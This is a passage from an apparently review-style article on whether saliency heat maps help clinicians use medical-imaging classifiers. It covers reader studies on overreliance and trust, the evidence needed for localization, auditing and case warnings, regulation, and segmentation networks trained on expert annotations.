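With heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones, whereas the radiologists followed more of both. The radiologists' ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones hardly changed, and most of their gain in accuracy came from agreeing more often with a classifier that was usually right. A missing component may be easier to verify than a faint nodule. The factory maps also came from a different method, which marks deviations from a faultless product.

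The radiologists' results for wrong predictions come from only five images. The classifier detected 71.4% of the lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, which means it missed two lesions and raised three false alarms. One unusually easy or difficult image among the five would noticeably change the result, however many radiologists read it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that heat maps make overreliance worse, and it provides no evidence that they prevent it.

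Whether a heat map helps overall then depends on how often the classifier is right. Let *q* be the share of correct predictions, *a* the gain in accuracy on them and *b* the loss on wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = q\,a - (1-q)\,b.$$

For the radiologists, *a* was 9.7 points and *b* was 6.9. With 45 of 50 predictions correct, the heat map raised accuracy by 8 points. The gain would disappear if only 42% of predictions were correct. Chapagai's DenseNet-121 fell below that level at NIH, where only 36% of its positive calls were correct. If *a* and *b* were the same for those calls, heat maps would lower accuracy by about 1 point. They could well be different, so a hospital should measure *a* and *b* on the kinds of prediction its clinicians will see.

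In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The team randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

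With a standard model and image-based explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points higher than without any AI, but this gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. The systematically biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset the harm. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a biased model, apparently this one, in which explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 points over predictions alone. They suggest that exposure to the biased model may have made participants trust the good explanations less. But clinicians who use a real classifier will also see some of its errors, so the smaller gain may be more realistic.

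Overreliance may have causes other than poor saliency methods. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. The researchers designed the heat maps by hand instead of computing them from a network. Neither these maps nor maps with added numerical details reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. A more faithful saliency method might therefore not solve the problem, because clinicians would still have to notice from the map that a suggestion may be wrong and act on that.

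### Trust and understanding

Results on trust look more favourable. A review by Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), found an increase in four of seven imaging studies. But trust that rises equally for correct and wrong predictions does not help a clinician decide which ones to accept. Only six of the 51 studies in the newer review explicitly tested whether explanations protected against wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of these studies, made matters worse in two, and had mixed or no effects in the other two.

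Clinicians' trust in a model is also only weakly related to whether they share its reasons for a diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists and a model each named the features that supported a diagnosis. For images where they agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was 0.087.

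Clinicians cannot reliably judge whether they have understood an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood the output better than they did. A hospital that surveys its staff about a new heat map could therefore get high ratings for a display that people misread.

### The argument about individual decisions

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations produced after a prediction offer false reassurance about individual patients. Chapagai and colleagues cite this argument in support of their own tests. One difficulty is that a heat map marks an area of the image without explaining why it mattered to the prediction. Radiologists have to infer the reason themselves, and they will tend to choose one that makes medical sense.

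Even a method that works well on average may say little about the patient at hand. Suppose 40% of a classifier's flags are correct, and that the map looks plausible for 90% of correct flags and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flag with a plausible map is correct is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.8} = 0.43.$$

The plausible map raised the probability that the flag was correct from 40% to 43%, even though maps looked plausible for nearly every correct flag. A plausible map is reassuring only if such maps are much rarer among wrong predictions than among correct ones.

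*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes critics who go further and would give up post hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions, in favor of models designed from the start so that people can inspect their reasoning. The review prefers such models where they perform comparably, but defends heat maps as a way to audit the black-box models that dominate current practice. An auditor can test a suspicion by altering the images, so a misleading map only wastes some time. A clinician deciding about one patient usually cannot run such a test.

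This defence works only if the maps tend to reveal shortcuts. They helped expose COVID-19 classifiers' reliance on side markers, but did poorly when Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested them on artefacts that the user did not already suspect. An auditor can therefore learn something from a map that highlights a marker, but normal-looking maps do not show that a model is free of shortcuts.

Others defend heat maps as one aid among several. The review compares them to cockpit instruments, which pilots use with their limitations in mind. If two saliency methods highlight very different regions, it advises radiologists to look at validation data, report the disagreement and make their own judgement rather than choose the map that matches their intuition. This is sensible, but it requires busy radiologists to discount a vivid picture, and the experiments on reliance give little reason to expect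 that most will. The favourable trial by Senoner and colleagues supports using heat maps to improve average accuracy, but it does not answer the objection about individual decisions, because the radiologists became no better at rejecting wrong predictions.

### Requirements for each use

According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, clinical practices already use saliency maps for quality assurance of software that reads chest radiographs. The evidence a practice needs depends on how it intends to use the maps.

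| Use | Evidence required | Study that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a finding | The map matches expert outlines better than an average annotation does, and about as well as another radiologist's markings do | Comparison with several radiologists on images kept out of training |
| Locate a finding | The bright region stays on the finding when the supplier retrains the classifier | Repeated training runs, with maps of different patients as a baseline |
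| Locate a finding | Accuracy holds at other hospitals | External test with separate results for each finding |
| Audit a model | The map depends on what the network learned and ranks image regions by their effect on the output | Weight randomization, and deletion and insertion compared with a random order |
| Audit a model | The map reveals a shortcut when the network uses it and does not suggest one when it doesn't | Networks with and without planted shortcuts, judged by people who do not know which is which |
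| Warn about one case | The map separates correct from wrong predictions better than confidence does alone | Error detection at an outside hospital, with all settings fixed in advance |
| Warn about one case | Clinicians overrule more wrong predictions without overruling more correct ones | Randomized reader study in which both groups see the prediction and its confidence |

A supplier offering one overlay for all three uses would have to meet every requirement in the table and repeat some of the tests after each update.

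An audit also needs enough images. Suppose a classifier relies on a chest tube in 2% of patients, and the map always shows this correctly. The chance that none of *n* randomly chosen maps highlights a tube is $0.98^n$, which is 36% for 50 maps and 5% for 150.

Reader studies may include too few wrong predictions to show how saliency maps affect clinicians in those cases. Researchers can deliberately include more errors than the classifier would normally make, but participants may then learn to distrust it. A larger set of images with a realistic error rate avoids this but takes longer to read. In either case, researchers should report results for correct and wrong predictions separately, because an average over both can hide a harmful effect.

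### Guidelines and law

Current guidance generally asks for transparency without prescribing heat maps. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, makes explainability one of six principles for trustworthy AI in health care. Chapagai and colleagues cite such guidance as one reason people expect heat maps to act as a safeguard. However, an untested map is weak evidence that a system is explainable, because the map may not explain the output at all.

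In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that analyses medical images, whether or not the software offers explanations. The 2026 review summarizes the nonbinding transparency principles that the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in June 2024. Under these principles, developers should tell users about a product's intended use, performance, limitations, data and monitoring after release, and, where appropriate, about the model itself. A developer could follow them closely by publishing separate error rates for each finding and hospital, which may help a clinician more than a saliency overlay would.

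The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. Providers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. The Act's individual right to an explanation of a decision does not extend to medical devices, so it does not entitle patients to a saliency map.

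The high-risk obligations do not apply yet either. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Hospitals that buy a classifier before then will themselves have to ask for evidence about its saliency maps.

### What researchers test in practice

Published research often falls short of these requirements. The preprint *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviews 78 studies of classifiers that recognize standard views of the fetus. It covers only studies that reported an explanation method or a measure of uncertainty.

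| What the study reported | Number of 78 studies |
|---|---|
| An explanation method | 63 |
| A class activation map or a relative, such as Grad-CAM | 48 |
| An external test | 27 |
| A quantitative measure of faithfulness | 22 |
| A comparison of explanations with sonographers' gaze or annotated anatomy | 9 |
| A user study showing better-calibrated trust or better decisions | 4 |

The review's count of 22 is probably too high, because it includes the pointing game as a measure of faithfulness, although the pointing game measures localization. Even by that count, about two thirds of the 63 studies with explanations reported no measure of faithfulness.

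The studies did better on CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging that its developers updated in 2024, with a median adherence of 71%. Such a checklist improves the description of a study, but a team can fully describe its heat maps without testing them on anyone. Twelve of the 78 studies concerned a regulated device, so the gap extends beyond early research.

### Training a network to find the disease

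A hospital that mainly wants locations can use a network trained on expert markings instead of a heat map. In the chest experiments by Arun and colleagues, a U-Net and a RetinaNet trained this way located disease better than every saliency method. The training loss explains why. If $y_u$ is 1 when an expert marked pixel *u* as diseased and 0 otherwise, and $p_u$ is the network's probability for that pixel, a common loss for outlining is

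$$L = -\sum_u \big[y_u\log p_u + (1-y_u)\log(1-p_u)\big].$$

Unlike a classifier, this segmentation network is penalized during training for every pixel it gets wrong. Its outline is also the prediction itself, so a hospital can check it against an expert's outline without having to establish whether it faithfully represents some other output.

The network can still use a shortcut, for example by detecting a chest tube and then outlining the dark area nearby, so developers have to test it separately on untreated patients. Better-placed marks may not reduce overreliance, since the hand-designed heat maps in the mammography experiment did not.

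The main obstacle is the time annotation takes. Arun's RetinaNet was trained on 4,870 radiographs with boxes around pneumonia. At 90 seconds per image, the limit Han and colleagues set for their radiologists, one person would need about 122 hours to draw those boxes. If three radiologists marked every image, they would need a combined 365 hours for a single finding. Outlines take longer than boxes, and for rare findings someone must search a much larger archive for examples.

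Testing a supplier's heat maps takes much less work. At the same speed, one radiologist could box 200 radiographs in five hours, and having three radiologists each box all 200 would take 15 hours in total. The same images could later be used to test a network trained on annotations, as long as they are kept out of its training data.
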